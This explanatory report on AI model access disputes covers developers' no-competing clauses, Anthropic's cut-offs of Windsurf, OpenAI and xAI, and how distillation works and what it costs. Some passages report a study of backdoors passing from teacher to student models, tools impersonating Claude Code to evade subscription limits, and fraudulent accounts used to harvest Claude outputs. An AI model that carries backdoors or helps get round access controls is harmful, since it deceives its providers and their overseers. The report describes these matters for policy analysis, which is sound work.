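# Should frontier AI developers be allowed to deny model access to rivals and outside evaluators?

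## What access do AI developers control, and what is the dispute about?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell most of the access to such models that businesses buy. Each runs its leading model on computers it owns or rents and sells customers the use of it without giving them a copy. Each therefore decides who may use its model, for which purposes, and how good the service will be. The dispute is over whether competition law, or some newer rule, should oblige a developer to serve a company that competes with it or a researcher whose findings may embarrass it.

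### How users reach a model

Training produces a model's weights, a very large set of numbers that encode patterns in the training data and determine how the model answers. A model is closed when its developer keeps the weights private. Outsiders can then use it only through access that the developer provides.

The best-known way to use a model is through a chat product such as ChatGPT, which the developer builds on top of its own model. Businesses more often use an application programming interface, or API, which lets their software send requests to a model and get answers without holding the model itself. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) gives the example of a startup whose medical diagnostics tool sends requests to another company's model. Training its own model could cost the startup hundreds of millions of dollars.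 API customers pay by usage. For Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic put on general sale in September 2026, the base price was $10 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $50 per million of output, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

Cloud companies also resell access. Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5 AI Models* lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft services alongside Anthropic's own API. Amazon's cloud arm offered Fable 5 in two ways when the model came out in June 2026 (AWS, 2026). One keeps the customer's data inside Amazon's infrastructure. In the other, Anthropic operates the service and Amazon handles billing. Developers can still set terms for customers who buy from a reseller. In its notice for Fable 5.1, AWS (2026) told customers that Anthropic applies extra data retention, safety review and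 access policies to the model on every platform that offers it.

Developers offer some models only to customers they have vetted. Claude Mythos 5 has the same underlying design as Fable 5 but fewer restrictions, and at launch Anthropic supplied it only to approved organisations, including cybersecurity and infrastructure companies. Access is limited because of what such a model can do. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that in Anthropic's testing, Mythos took 31 minutes to write working attack code for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows. OpenAI similarly gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners.

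The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters, and anyone with enough computing power can download, run and adapt them. Examples include Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's models, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Once users have the model on their own machines, the developer cannot cut off their access, though it may still have a contract with them. Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) point out in *AI Neutrality* that Meta requires heavy users of Llama to sign a licence, and that a developer could in theory use licence terms to favour some customers over others. Even so, the dispute over access is mostly about closed models.

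### Who asks for access, and why

Application companies build products on a model that somebody else trained. Investors sometimes call these products "wrappers" because they have little substance without the model. Such companies are common. Ramzanali and Wheeler report that nine in ten companies in the summer 2025 class of Y Combinator, a startup incubator, had AI at their core, and that nearly all depended on Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Application companies need continued access to the model at the price, speed and quality that similar customers get, and ideally at the quality that the developer's own products get.

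Access has become a point of dispute for companies that build applications on these models, because the developers now sell applications too. Anthropic launched a coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025, and a year later added tools for legal and financial work, after which shares in the information companies RELX and Thomson Reuters fell. According to *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026), from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, developers made this move because general-purpose models were becoming hard to tell apart. Selling access alone therefore promised thin margins, and the developers needed to earn more to pay for their data centres. As a result, a coding startup may buy its main input from a competitor.

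Rival developers have less need for a model to build into their products. They want to compare it with their own, learn from it, or have their engineers work with it. OpenAI connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models on coding, writing and safety, until Anthropic cut off its access in August 2025. A rival can also use a model for distillation, which means training another model, usually a weaker one, on its outputs. The weaker model may gain some of the stronger one's abilities without the developer having to repeat the work that produced them. Developers distrust a rival's request for an account in large part because the same account can be used for both comparison and distillation.

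Outside evaluators are people or organizations independent of the developer that test a model's capabilities, safety or honesty. They aren't building a product on the model. They want to ask it many difficult questions, know which version they are testing, and publish their findings. They need to ask some questions that the developer forbids to ordinary users, because testing whether a model will help with a cyberattack means asking it for help with one. A rival can also do an evaluator's work, since OpenAI's comparison of Claude with its own models touched on safety too. Anyone writing a rule that admits evaluators but excludes rivals will have to decide how to treat such cases.

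### Forms of denial

The simplest way for a developer to deny access is to refuse to open an account or to close an existing one. Anthropic closed the account of Windsurf, a coding startup, in 2025. A developer can also block companies that use its models through another company's product. In January 2026 Anthropic blocked xAI, which had been using Claude through a coding tool called Cursor.

A developer can also leave a customer's account open but forbid certain uses, possibly including the one the customer wanted most. The most contested example is the no-competing clause, which bars customers from using a model or its outputs to build a competing model or product. Contract terms can also restrict benchmarking or safety testing.

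A developer can also weaken service in ways that are harder to see, by slowing a customer's requests, capping their number, charging more, or answering with a less able model. Ramzanali and Rajan accept that there are honest reasons to do this, such as limiting spam or floods of hostile traffic, but worry that a customer would struggle to tell these from commercial reasons. They cite a Federal Trade Commission inquiry which found that a cloud company had given a large AI developer, its partner, priority over a startup in the supply of leading chips. Anthropic reduced Fable 5's ability to help build technology that might compete with Anthropic's own, but notified users when this happened. The education company DeepLearning.AI objected in *Behold Mythos!* that people should be able to put a product to any legitimate use, and asked readers to imagine Microsoft barring developers from writing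 rivals to its applications on Windows.

Finally, a developer can answer every request and still withhold the model's reasoning. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Users of Fable 5 can adjust how deeply it reasons but cannot see the raw text. This may matter little to a company that builds applications, but a rival loses material it could have trained on, and an evaluator loses evidence about how the model arrived at its answer.

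### The legal ideas

Competition law in the US and Europe starts from a firm's freedom to choose its customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which helps enforce US antitrust law, says that "any business — even a monopolist — may choose its business partners." The FTC traces this principle, which is more than a century old, to a Supreme Court ruling that left intact a private trader's "independent discretion as to parties with whom he will deal," provided that the trader had no purpose of creating or maintaining a monopoly. Lawyers call it a refusal to deal when a firm uses this freedom against a rival or customer, either by not supplying it or by supplying it only on terms that amount to a refusal.

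The exceptions depend first on whether the firm acted alone. Section 1 of the US *Sherman Act* of 1890 applies only when at least two parties are involved. It bans every contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade, though courts have long read it to cover only unreasonable restraints, according to an FTC guide. Section 2 also applies to a single firm that monopolizes a market or attempts to. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each decided separately not to serve a certain startup, each decision would be a unilateral refusal and generally lawful. If the three agreed not to serve it, they might be committing an illegal boycott, though similar contract terms alone would not amount to an agreement. The FTC regards agreements to boycott as especially suspect when the group has market power.

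Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in September 2026 (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They allege that the companies unlawfully agreed to slow AI development, largely through public statements that their leaders made on a single day. AI companies have also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they could coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The suit is about the pace of development, not access, but developers that agreed among themselves whom to keep away from dangerous models would have to consider the same law.

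Whether competition law restricts a firm that acts alone depends almost entirely on its market power. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) define market power as the ability to keep prices profitably above the competitive level for a period of time, or to keep output, quality, variety or innovation below it. Measuring it requires first defining the relevant market, which is the range of products customers could realistically switch to. Ramzanali and Rajan quote estimates by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, that Anthropic received 40% of business spending on model APIs in 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. OpenAI's share had been half at the end of 2023. A narrower market, such as models good enough for professional coding, would give different shares. So would a wider one that included the open-weight models people run themselves, because much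 of that use doesn't appear as API spending.

In the EU, Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits any abuse of a dominant position that may affect trade between member states (European Union, 2016). Its examples of abuse include limiting technical development to the detriment of consumers and treating equivalent customers differently in ways that put some at a competitive disadvantage. Dominance itself is lawful. The European Commission treats a market share of 50% or more, held over a sustained period, as evidence of dominance in all but exceptional circumstances, and considers dominance generally unlikely below 40%. It also cautions that a high share may not last in fast-growing markets with short innovation cycles, which is relevant here because the market leader changed within two years.

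An essential facility is an input that a dominant firm controls and that rivals need to compete but cannot reasonably duplicate. The idea goes back to a 1912 US Supreme Court case that required the owners of railroad bridges across the Mississippi to let competing railroads cross. For much of the last century, American lawyers thought that a firm with such a facility had to share it, even if it had gained its monopoly lawfully. The Congressional Research Service's *The Distinction Between Monopoly and Monopolization in Antitrust Law* notes that a 2004 ruling about telephone networks, *Verizon v. Trinko*, put that in doubt. The Supreme Court has never endorsed the doctrine by name. European lawyers discuss the same problem as "refusal to supply".

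An example in the legal scholar Erik Hovenkamp's *The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech* (2022) helps to show why application companies and rival developers have different claims. A firm has built the only satellites that can bring fast internet to rural homes, and it refuses to let another company use them to sell a competing internet service. Hovenkamp would mostly leave that refusal alone, because a firm that expected to share its satellites with direct competitors might never have launched them. If the owner also sells internet telephone calls and blocks every other calling service from its network, a duty to deal would leave its satellite monopoly intact and only stop it from using that monopoly to take over a second market. Hovenkamp argues that courts should judge the two refusals by different standards, and complains that American courts apply a single standard that plaintiffs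 almost never meet.

A developer that wants to train a competitor to Claude on Claude's outputs resembles the would-be internet provider. A coding startup that loses access to Claude while Anthropic sells Claude Code resembles the blocked calling service. The analogy is loose in one respect, because Hovenkamp's satellites have no competitor and there is more than one frontier model. The example doesn't cover academic testers, who sell nothing in competition with the model's developer, so their claim to access has to rest mainly on something other than competition law.

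### The case on each side

Those who want a duty to give access argue that frontier models have become infrastructure. Thousands of companies depend on a few suppliers that now compete with them. A supplier could beat a rival's coding tool by cutting off its access to the model instead of building a better tool. Ramzanali and Wheeler note that lawmakers responded to the same conflict of interest in railroads, telegraphs and telephones by requiring non-discriminatory service. They and Rajan propose a neutrality rule for AI models, under which a developer would have to treat similarly situated customers, including its own products, alike in access, price, speed and quality. Rajan and Ramzanali would allow exceptions for unlawful activity, for the AI efforts of adversarial nations, and for misuse that creates fraud or security risks. They are not reassured that the leading model changes often,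 because a few months in the lead may be long enough for a developer to put a startup out of business. The argument for evaluator access is that if a developer can choose its evaluators and stop an evaluation, the public has little more than the developer's word for what the model can do.

The first argument on the developers' side is that a company that has spent billions on a model has less reason to build the next one if competitors may use it to catch up, and those competitors have less reason to build their own. John Taladay, a competition lawyer writing in CPI Antitrust Chronicle's *Essential Digital Facilities* (2023), also objects that forced access benefits a party that has no right to the asset and presumably put no money into it. Brookings favours a non-discrimination rule but concedes that in early 2026 a startup cut off by one developer could move to equally capable models from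 two others, or to cheap open-weight models from China. Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, is sceptical of early intervention more generally, and finds that the ties between cloud platforms and developers, which worry many regulators, most likely reflect an efficient division of labour.

Requiring a developer to serve everyone creates a greater risk of misuse when the product is a model that can write attack code in half an hour than when it is a railroad bridge. The developer would lose its simplest way of keeping such a model from criminals. It cannot easily tell criminals from evaluators by their requests, because an honest test of a dangerous ability and an attempt to use it may be worded identically.

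## What do developers' terms forbid, and whom have they cut off?

The standard contracts that businesses accept when they buy API access from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google all include a clause against competing. Anthropic's clause covers competing products of every kind, while OpenAI's and Google's cover only competing models. A startup that builds an application without training its own model therefore faces less risk under those two clauses.

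### The wording of the clauses

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid customers to "access the Services to build a competing product or service" unless Anthropic expressly approves. The clause gives training a competing model and reselling the service as examples. The same contract lets customers build products on Claude and offer them to their own users, so the scope of the ban depends on the word "competing", which the contract does not define. When Anthropic sold little besides a chatbot and an API, few application companies competed with it. Now that it also sells coding, legal and financial tools, a company can become a competitor without changing its own product. Brookings points out that Anthropic could treat Cursor's coding tool, or another company's legal application, as a prohibited attempt to compete.

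The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement is narrower. It bars customers from using the model's output to "develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services". A coding startup that builds on OpenAI's models without training any complies with that clause, even if its product competes with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Customers may use outputs to train models that sort or classify data, such as spam filters, as long as they don't distribute or sell those models. They may also fine-tune OpenAI's own models through its paid service. A newer version took effect in January 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. In March 2026, Brookings was still quoting an OpenAI ban on using outputs to develop competing models.

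Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) forbid customers from using the service to "develop models that compete with the Services", and list no exceptions. Google is stricter about the feature that bases Gemini's answers on Google search results. Customers may not train any model on those answers, even one that doesn't compete with Google.

The widest ban appears in an earlier version of xAI's *Terms of Service* for businesses, which barred customers from using the service to help develop any product "similar to or competitive with" xAI's own. Among other limits on the ban, xAI could approve an exception in a customer's order form. The company has since reissued its business terms under the name SpaceXSI.

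Individual Claude subscribers accept a separate contract. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) ban developing competing products, including by training "any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". Read literally, that clause covers any model, competing or not, so a student who trained a small spam filter on Claude's answers would break the contract. It could also be read as covering only models that compete with Claude.

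| Contract | What customers may not build | What they may not use to build it | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, business | Any competing product or service, including models | The service | Anthropic's express approval |
| Anthropic, consumer | Any competing product or service, with training "any" AI model as an example | The service | None listed |
| OpenAI, business (May 2025) | Competing models | Outputs | Classifiers kept in-house; fine-tuning OpenAI's models |
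| Google, Gemini API (March 2026) | Competing models | The service | None listed |
| xAI, business (earlier version) | Any similar or competing product or service | The service | Include approval in the order form |

Brookings writes that each major provider has an explicit policy that lets it disconnect competing application developers. Anthropic's wording supports this, but OpenAI's and Google's clauses are narrower. A customer therefore doesn't breach its contract with OpenAI merely by competing with OpenAI's applications. Application companies still have no permanent right to OpenAI's or Google's models, since a supplier can also let a contract lapse.

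A ban on using the service and a ban on using its outputs cover much of the same conduct. Both cover distillation, which trains a new model on an existing model's outputs, when the new model is a competitor. A ban on using the service also covers a rival's engineers who ask the model to write or debug their training software. OpenAI's ban on using outputs probably covers much of this too, because code that a model writes is output.

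Comparing models is harder to classify. Suppose a developer puts the same thousand questions to Claude and to its own unreleased model. It copies nothing from Claude into the new model, but it learns where the new model is weak and can train it to improve there. Whether this counts as using Claude "to build" a competitor depends on how closely the testing is tied to development. The Anthropic, OpenAI and Google clauses contain no exception for benchmarking or safety testing.

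The ban on training rival models applies to outputs that customers otherwise own. Anthropic and OpenAI assign their rights in a model's outputs to the customer, and Google disclaims ownership of what Gemini generates. A customer can therefore own a piece of text and still breach the contract by training a rival model on it. Whether a court would enforce the ban is a separate question.

### How a developer may end access

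Anthropic can end a business contract with 30 days' notice, without giving a reason. It can suspend an account sooner if it reasonably believes that the customer, or one of the customer's users, is breaking the no-competing clause. It then promises only to make reasonable efforts to give written notice and to restore service once the customer has fixed the problem. It can also suspend a customer if serving it would materially raise Anthropic's costs.

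A suspended customer has limited remedies. Anthropic accepts no liability for profits or data lost through a suspension and sends most disputes to a single arbitrator in San Francisco or Dublin. Either side can still ask a court for an order such as an injunction.

OpenAI's May 2025 agreement gave business customers more protection during the contract term. Apart from a few special cases such as insolvency, OpenAI could end the agreement early only if the customer committed a serious breach and failed to correct it within 30 days of written notice. It too could suspend service sooner for a violation, a legal requirement or a "security emergency", which it defined to include security risks, credible risks of harm and legal liability for OpenAI.

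### Windsurf, June 2025

Windsurf made a coding tool that relied heavily on Claude. By April 2025 it had annualised revenue of $100 million, and OpenAI had begun talks to buy it for $3 billion, according to Ramzanali and Rajan. In early May the press reported that the two companies had reached a deal. About four weeks later, before either company had announced a deal, Anthropic told Windsurf that it would end its API access to Claude 3 Sonnet models within five days. Anthropic's current standard terms provide for 30 days, although a customer of Windsurf's size may have had its own contract. Some of Windsurf's users left for competing tools.

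An Anthropic spokesperson first explained the decision as a matter of "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships". When a reporter asked about it at a conference two days after the notice, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that the company wanted to serve customers who would keep working with it, and that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI".

The two explanations are compatible. If Anthropic was short of computing power, it had to turn some demand away, and Windsurf was an obvious candidate because it was about to join Anthropic's main competitor. In that case, rivalry still explains why Anthropic chose Windsurf over other customers.

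Ramzanali and Rajan, like Brookings, suspect a further motive, because Anthropic was selling Claude Code, then a few months old, to the same programmers. Later events count somewhat against this. OpenAI never completed the purchase, in part because Windsurf worried about how OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft would affect its product. In July 2025 Google paid $2.4 billion in a deal that brought it Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders. Cognition, which makes a rival coding tool called Devin, bought the rest of the company. By that November Windsurf was offering Anthropic's models alongside more than 20 others, and its default model was based on Claude. Windsurf still competed with Claude Code just as directly, and the main change was that OpenAI was no longer about to own it. Anthropic may also have had more capacity by then, so this evidence is only suggestive.

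### OpenAI, August 2025, and xAI, January 2026

According to Brookings, when Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025, it explained that OpenAI had used the models to test GPT-5 before its launch. This stated reason concerned rivalry, and it shows that Anthropic can treat a competitor's comparison tests as grounds for ending access. Some of OpenAI's tests resembled an outside evaluator's work, but OpenAI ran them alongside a product it was about to sell against Claude. There is therefore a fairly strong case that they were part of "building" a competitor, even though the clause does not mention testing.

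xAI's staff reached Claude through Cursor, and Brookings reports that xAI relied on the tool to help train and test its own model. When Anthropic blocked xAI, it went on supplying Cursor. Ramzanali and Rajan regard this as an abuse of a gatekeeper's position, because Anthropic had reached past its own customer to exclude a customer of that customer.

Anthropic's standard terms allow for this. A business customer must not support anyone else's attempt to build a competing product, and its users must also comply with the terms. If a user breaks them, Anthropic may suspend all or part of the customer's access. A company in Cursor's position therefore has a strong reason to cooperate when Anthropic objects to one of its users. Neither Brookings nor Ramzanali and Rajan report a reason from Anthropic for the block, but the circumstances suggest that rivalry was the reason. xAI's earlier terms would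 have barred Anthropic from using xAI's model, Grok, in the same way.

Cursor is one of Anthropic's best customers and also one of its closest competitors in applications. Brookings cites an estimate from the market research company CB Insights that Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot have roughly equal shares of the market for AI coding tools, and together more than 70% of it. Anthropic's clause is broad enough to exclude Cursor, though the only companies Anthropic is known to have excluded under its policy on rivals are two developers of competing models and one startup that a third party expected to become part of such a developer. Application companies have reason to worry about the wording, but these cases are weak evidence that Anthropic cuts off independent companies simply for selling a better application.

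Enforcement is also incomplete. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has admitted that the company doesn't perfectly prevent other model makers from using Claude internally. Blocking a company's account does little to stop its employees from reaching the model through another product.

### Coding tools that use a Claude subscription

Also in January 2026, Anthropic acted against outside coding tools that let people use Claude through their personal subscriptions, which charge a recurring fee rather than by usage. Some tools, including OpenCode, identified themselves to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code so that subscribers could avoid paying API prices. Anthropic blocked these tools from 9 January, according to AI Hackers, a small website that summarises the terms of AI products. Ramzanali and Rajan cite a VentureBeat report of the same date on Anthropic's action against both third-party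 tools and rivals.

The AI Report's *Anthropic Clarifies Terms for Third-Party AI Agents, Impacting OpenClaw Users* describes how Anthropic also restricted the use of subscription logins in outside agents on 18 February and urged users to switch to API keys. One such agent is OpenClaw, an open-source program that uses a model to carry out tasks. This may have been a smaller change than it sounded, because the consumer terms of October 2025 already banned automated access unless the user had an API key or Anthropic's permission.

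AI Hackers links the January block to usage limits, which Anthropic enforces by banning accounts that evade them through imitation. That reason has more to do with capacity and price than with rivalry. Automated tools can send requests around the clock, and a subscription priced for a person typing requests may not cover the cost.

The block still affects competition between coding tools. OpenCode users can use Claude with an API key, but they have to pay by usage, while Claude Code users can use the same model under a subscription. For heavy users, the price difference could decide which tool they choose. An advocate of neutrality would call this favouritism towards Anthropic's own product. Anthropic could answer that it sells a discounted bundle, as many companies do, and that every outside tool can buy API access on published terms.

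### Limits by country

Developers also exclude customers by location. Anthropic requires business customers to follow its policy on supported countries and regions, and may ask them to verify their identity. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement barred use outside a list of supported countries and allowed OpenAI to suspend access for violations. It also required customers to confirm that neither they nor their users were on US lists of restricted parties. Google limits use of the Gemini API to regions where it offers the service.

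The country limits rest partly on legal duties. Anthropic can end a contract immediately, rather than after the usual 30 days, if it reasonably believes that the law prohibits it from supplying the customer. Much of the sanctions and export law involved is based on national security, but national security is not among the published reasons for cutting off Windsurf and OpenAI. Unlike a no-competing clause, the country limits apply even if the customer doesn't intend to compete, so they exclude a hospital in an unsupported country as well as an AI developer there.

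### Do other developers act in the same way?

The best-known cut-offs are Anthropic's, and Brookings describes enforcement only by Anthropic. OpenAI and Google may also restrict rivals' access without the public knowing. Developers don't have to announce that they have closed an account, and a startup that loses its main supplier may prefer to keep quiet while it finds another. The public learned about Windsurf's cut-off largely because Windsurf issued a statement and its users complained.

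OpenAI has similar incentives. Ramzanali and Rajan note that its startup fund has invested in Harvey, a legal technology company that uses OpenAI's models among others. OpenAI could gain from giving Harvey better service than competing legal startups, though Ramzanali and Rajan report no evidence that it has done so. Mike Krieger, then Anthropic's chief product officer, told a reporter that competing with API customers was a "delicate question for all of the labs".

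## How much does a rival gain by training on another model's outputs?

One of developers' main worries about serving a rival is distillation, in which the rival trains its own model on the outputs of theirs. Distillation supplies cheap training data and can quickly improve a model at particular skills, such as mathematics or coding. It can't reproduce a whole model, and the rival still has to do much of the training itself. US officials and AI researchers disagree about how much of Chinese developers' recent progress distillation explains.

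### How distillation works

A language model writes one token at a time. Before each one, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In the classic form of distillation, which Google researchers published in 2015, a "student" model learns to match the probabilities of a "teacher". Both models read the same text. The training software compares their probabilities for the next token, adjusts the student's weights slightly to bring the two closer, and moves on. It measures the mismatch by the cross-entropy

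$$L = -\sum_{v} p(v)\,\ln q(v)$$

where $p(v)$ is the teacher's probability for token $v$, $q(v)$ is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. For a given teacher, $L$ is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

Suppose the text is "The capital of Australia is" and only three continuations are possible. The teacher gives Canberra a probability of 0.7, Sydney 0.2 and Melbourne 0.1, while the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The cross-entropy is 0.7 × 0.693 + 0.2 × 1.204 + 0.1 × 1.609, or about 0.887. If the student matched the teacher's probabilities exactly, it would be about 0.802. From this single position, the student learns both the right answer and the probability the teacher gives each wrong one.

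A rival that uses an API usually can't train on the teacher's full probabilities. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, explains that APIs don't expose the information that classic distillation needs. The rival gets only text to use as training data. If the teacher writes "Canberra", training treats that answer as certain. When the student gives Canberra a probability of 0.5, the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.693, and training pushes that probability towards 1. One time in five the teacher would write "Sydney", and the student would learn that instead. If the rival asked the same question thousands of times, these pushes would average out and the student would still approach the teacher's probabilities. That would be expensive, so in practice each question teaches the student less than the full probabilities would.

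*Inherited or Learned?* (2026) gives some idea of how much is lost when a student model is trained only on a teacher model's text, rather than on its full output probabilities. It measured how strongly a backdoor, a hidden behaviour implanted in the teacher, appeared in the student. Training on text alone transferred 77% as much of the backdoor as training on full probabilities in an experiment with Qwen models, and 49% as much in one with Llama models. A backdoor is an unusual thing to teach, and general skills may transfer at different rates.

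### What students learn from their teachers

By 2024, researchers were openly training models on the outputs of American models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a November 2024 paper in which a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. The team translated them with a second OpenAI model and further trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in Chinese and English. The team also warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs.

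Training on a small set of another model's answers brings a small gain. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026), researchers trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 1,000 answers from a Llama model with 70 billion. The Qwen model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 67.3% to between 68.7% and 69.4%, depending on the questions and format. On the harder MATH500, it rose from 32.6% to between 34% and 38%.

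Larger efforts have done much better. DeepSeek's R1 is an open-weight model that reasons at length before answering. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, compares R1 with Qwen models trained on its outputs.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
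| Student, largest | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came within ten points of its teacher on every test. The smallest did fairly well on MATH but fell far short of its teacher on AIME, and its GPQA score was not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Distillation would therefore look far more powerful in a study that reported only MATH than in one that reported only GPQA.

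Epoch AI has the same difficulty in estimating how much computing power distillation saves. On GPQA, the students needed several times less pre-training than ordinary models with similar scores, and on MATH they needed at least hundreds of times less. Epoch AI distrusts such a large difference between two tests. It tentatively estimates a several-fold saving across a broad range of abilities, and doubts that this would make up for having a tenth of a competitor's computing power. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

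Students can also copy the form of a teacher's answers better than their substance. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) tested a student with fewer than a billion parameters that learned to summarise text, among other tasks. Training closed 92% of the gap between the untrained student and the teacher in the length of the summaries, but only 12% of the gap in their faithfulness to the source. Because the student was so small, the result applies more to cheap models for phones than to a rival at the frontier.

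Distillation has also become a smaller part of training. Developers now use reinforcement learning for much of a model's final training. The model attempts many problems, software checks the results, and training strengthens whatever worked. Because the model has to learn from its own attempts, another model's answers are no substitute. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, writes that distilled data mostly serves to get a model started, and reinforcement learning then produces the large gains. DeepSeek showed that developers can skip even that first step when it trained one version of R1 without any examples of reasoning, though less efficiently.

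In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, written later in 2026, Lambert agrees that distillation now matters less than it did. He expects it to help most when a developer enters a field where it is weak, such as advanced physics. The strongest model isn't always the best teacher, and some teachers make a student worse. Beren and Lambert have both helped build models using other models' outputs, so they have a professional interest in the practice. But their account of how training works is consistent with Epoch AI's, which also concludes that distillation can't replace reinforcement learning.

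### The disputed record

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI accused the company of distilling its models but declined to give details of the evidence, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI repeated the complaint in a letter to a House committee on 12 February 2026, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American developers, according to the Taipei Times (2026). The News reported that OpenAI had traced some of the activity to accounts associated with DeepSeek employees. Yusuf Mahmood noted in written testimony to the same committee that Google and xAI have made similar accusations against Chinese companies.

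Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published later that February, gave the most detailed figures. Anthropic said three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude: over 13 million by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and over 150,000 by DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic said it had used technical data to link each campaign to its company with high confidence, but it didn't publish the underlying records.

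Interconnects judged DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to have mattered much to its next model, while the other two companies had collected enough to improve theirs meaningfully. The judgment about DeepSeek is less certain, because Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens of data, and 150,000 exchanges could come close to that if they were long.

The US government went further than the companies. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from September, named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu AI) as well as the three companies that Anthropic had accused. It described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and based this largely on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The volume of queries shows how hard the companies tried,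 but measuring how much they gained would require comparing models trained with and without the American models' outputs, and the advisory reports no such comparison.

Some of its details are also doubtful. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled to train R1 and V3 by mid-2025, but GPT-5 had not launched by then. They write that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have affected K3. The agencies may have evidence that they can't publish, but such mistakes are a reason for caution about their broader conclusion.

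Helen Toner, who directs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, had reached a different view that spring. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026), she said there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were distilling American models. But she thought distillation was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they kept up, and pointed to their own innovation and other ways secrets leak.

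Reuters found the same disagreement in November 2026 after reviewing more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. According to AsiaOne, a US official said Washington regarded industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Chinese officials had told their American counterparts in July that distillation was a standard technique and that they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. The documents show that distillation is widespread in Chinese industry, but not how far behind Chinese models would be without it.

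### What the queries would cost

Interconnects estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The split between input and output is unknown. At Claude Fable 5.1's prices of $10 and $50 per million tokens respectively, the bill would be:

| Mix of tokens | 150 billion tokens | 400 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All input | $1.5 million | $4 million |
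| Half input, half output | $4.5 million | $12 million |
| All output | $7.5 million | $20 million |

These figures are rough. The companies queried earlier Claude models, which may have had different prices, and the US agencies say Chinese developers saved money by buying subscriptions in bulk.

Toner puts the cost of training a leading model at tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. The queries would cost between 1.5% and 20% as much as a $100 million training run, but they provide only training data. The rival must still train a base model, run its own reinforcement learning and pay for experiments. Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs.

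It would be better to compare the cost of the queries with the cost of getting the same data from another source. Beren says that collecting examples from a model is vastly cheaper than paying human experts to write them, and nearly as good. Developers pay companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor billions of dollars for expert-written material. A few million dollars' worth of queries could therefore save a rival many times what it spent on them, though nobody has published a figure for the saving.

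The US agencies also complain that the well-known figure of $5.6 million for DeepSeek's training cost leaves out the true cost of distilled data. On the same assumptions as above, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic detected would have cost DeepSeek less than $190,000, too little to change the total much. The agencies may mean the cost of queries to other developers' models, or the money that American companies spent to make those models good enough to copy.

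### Is distillation free-riding?

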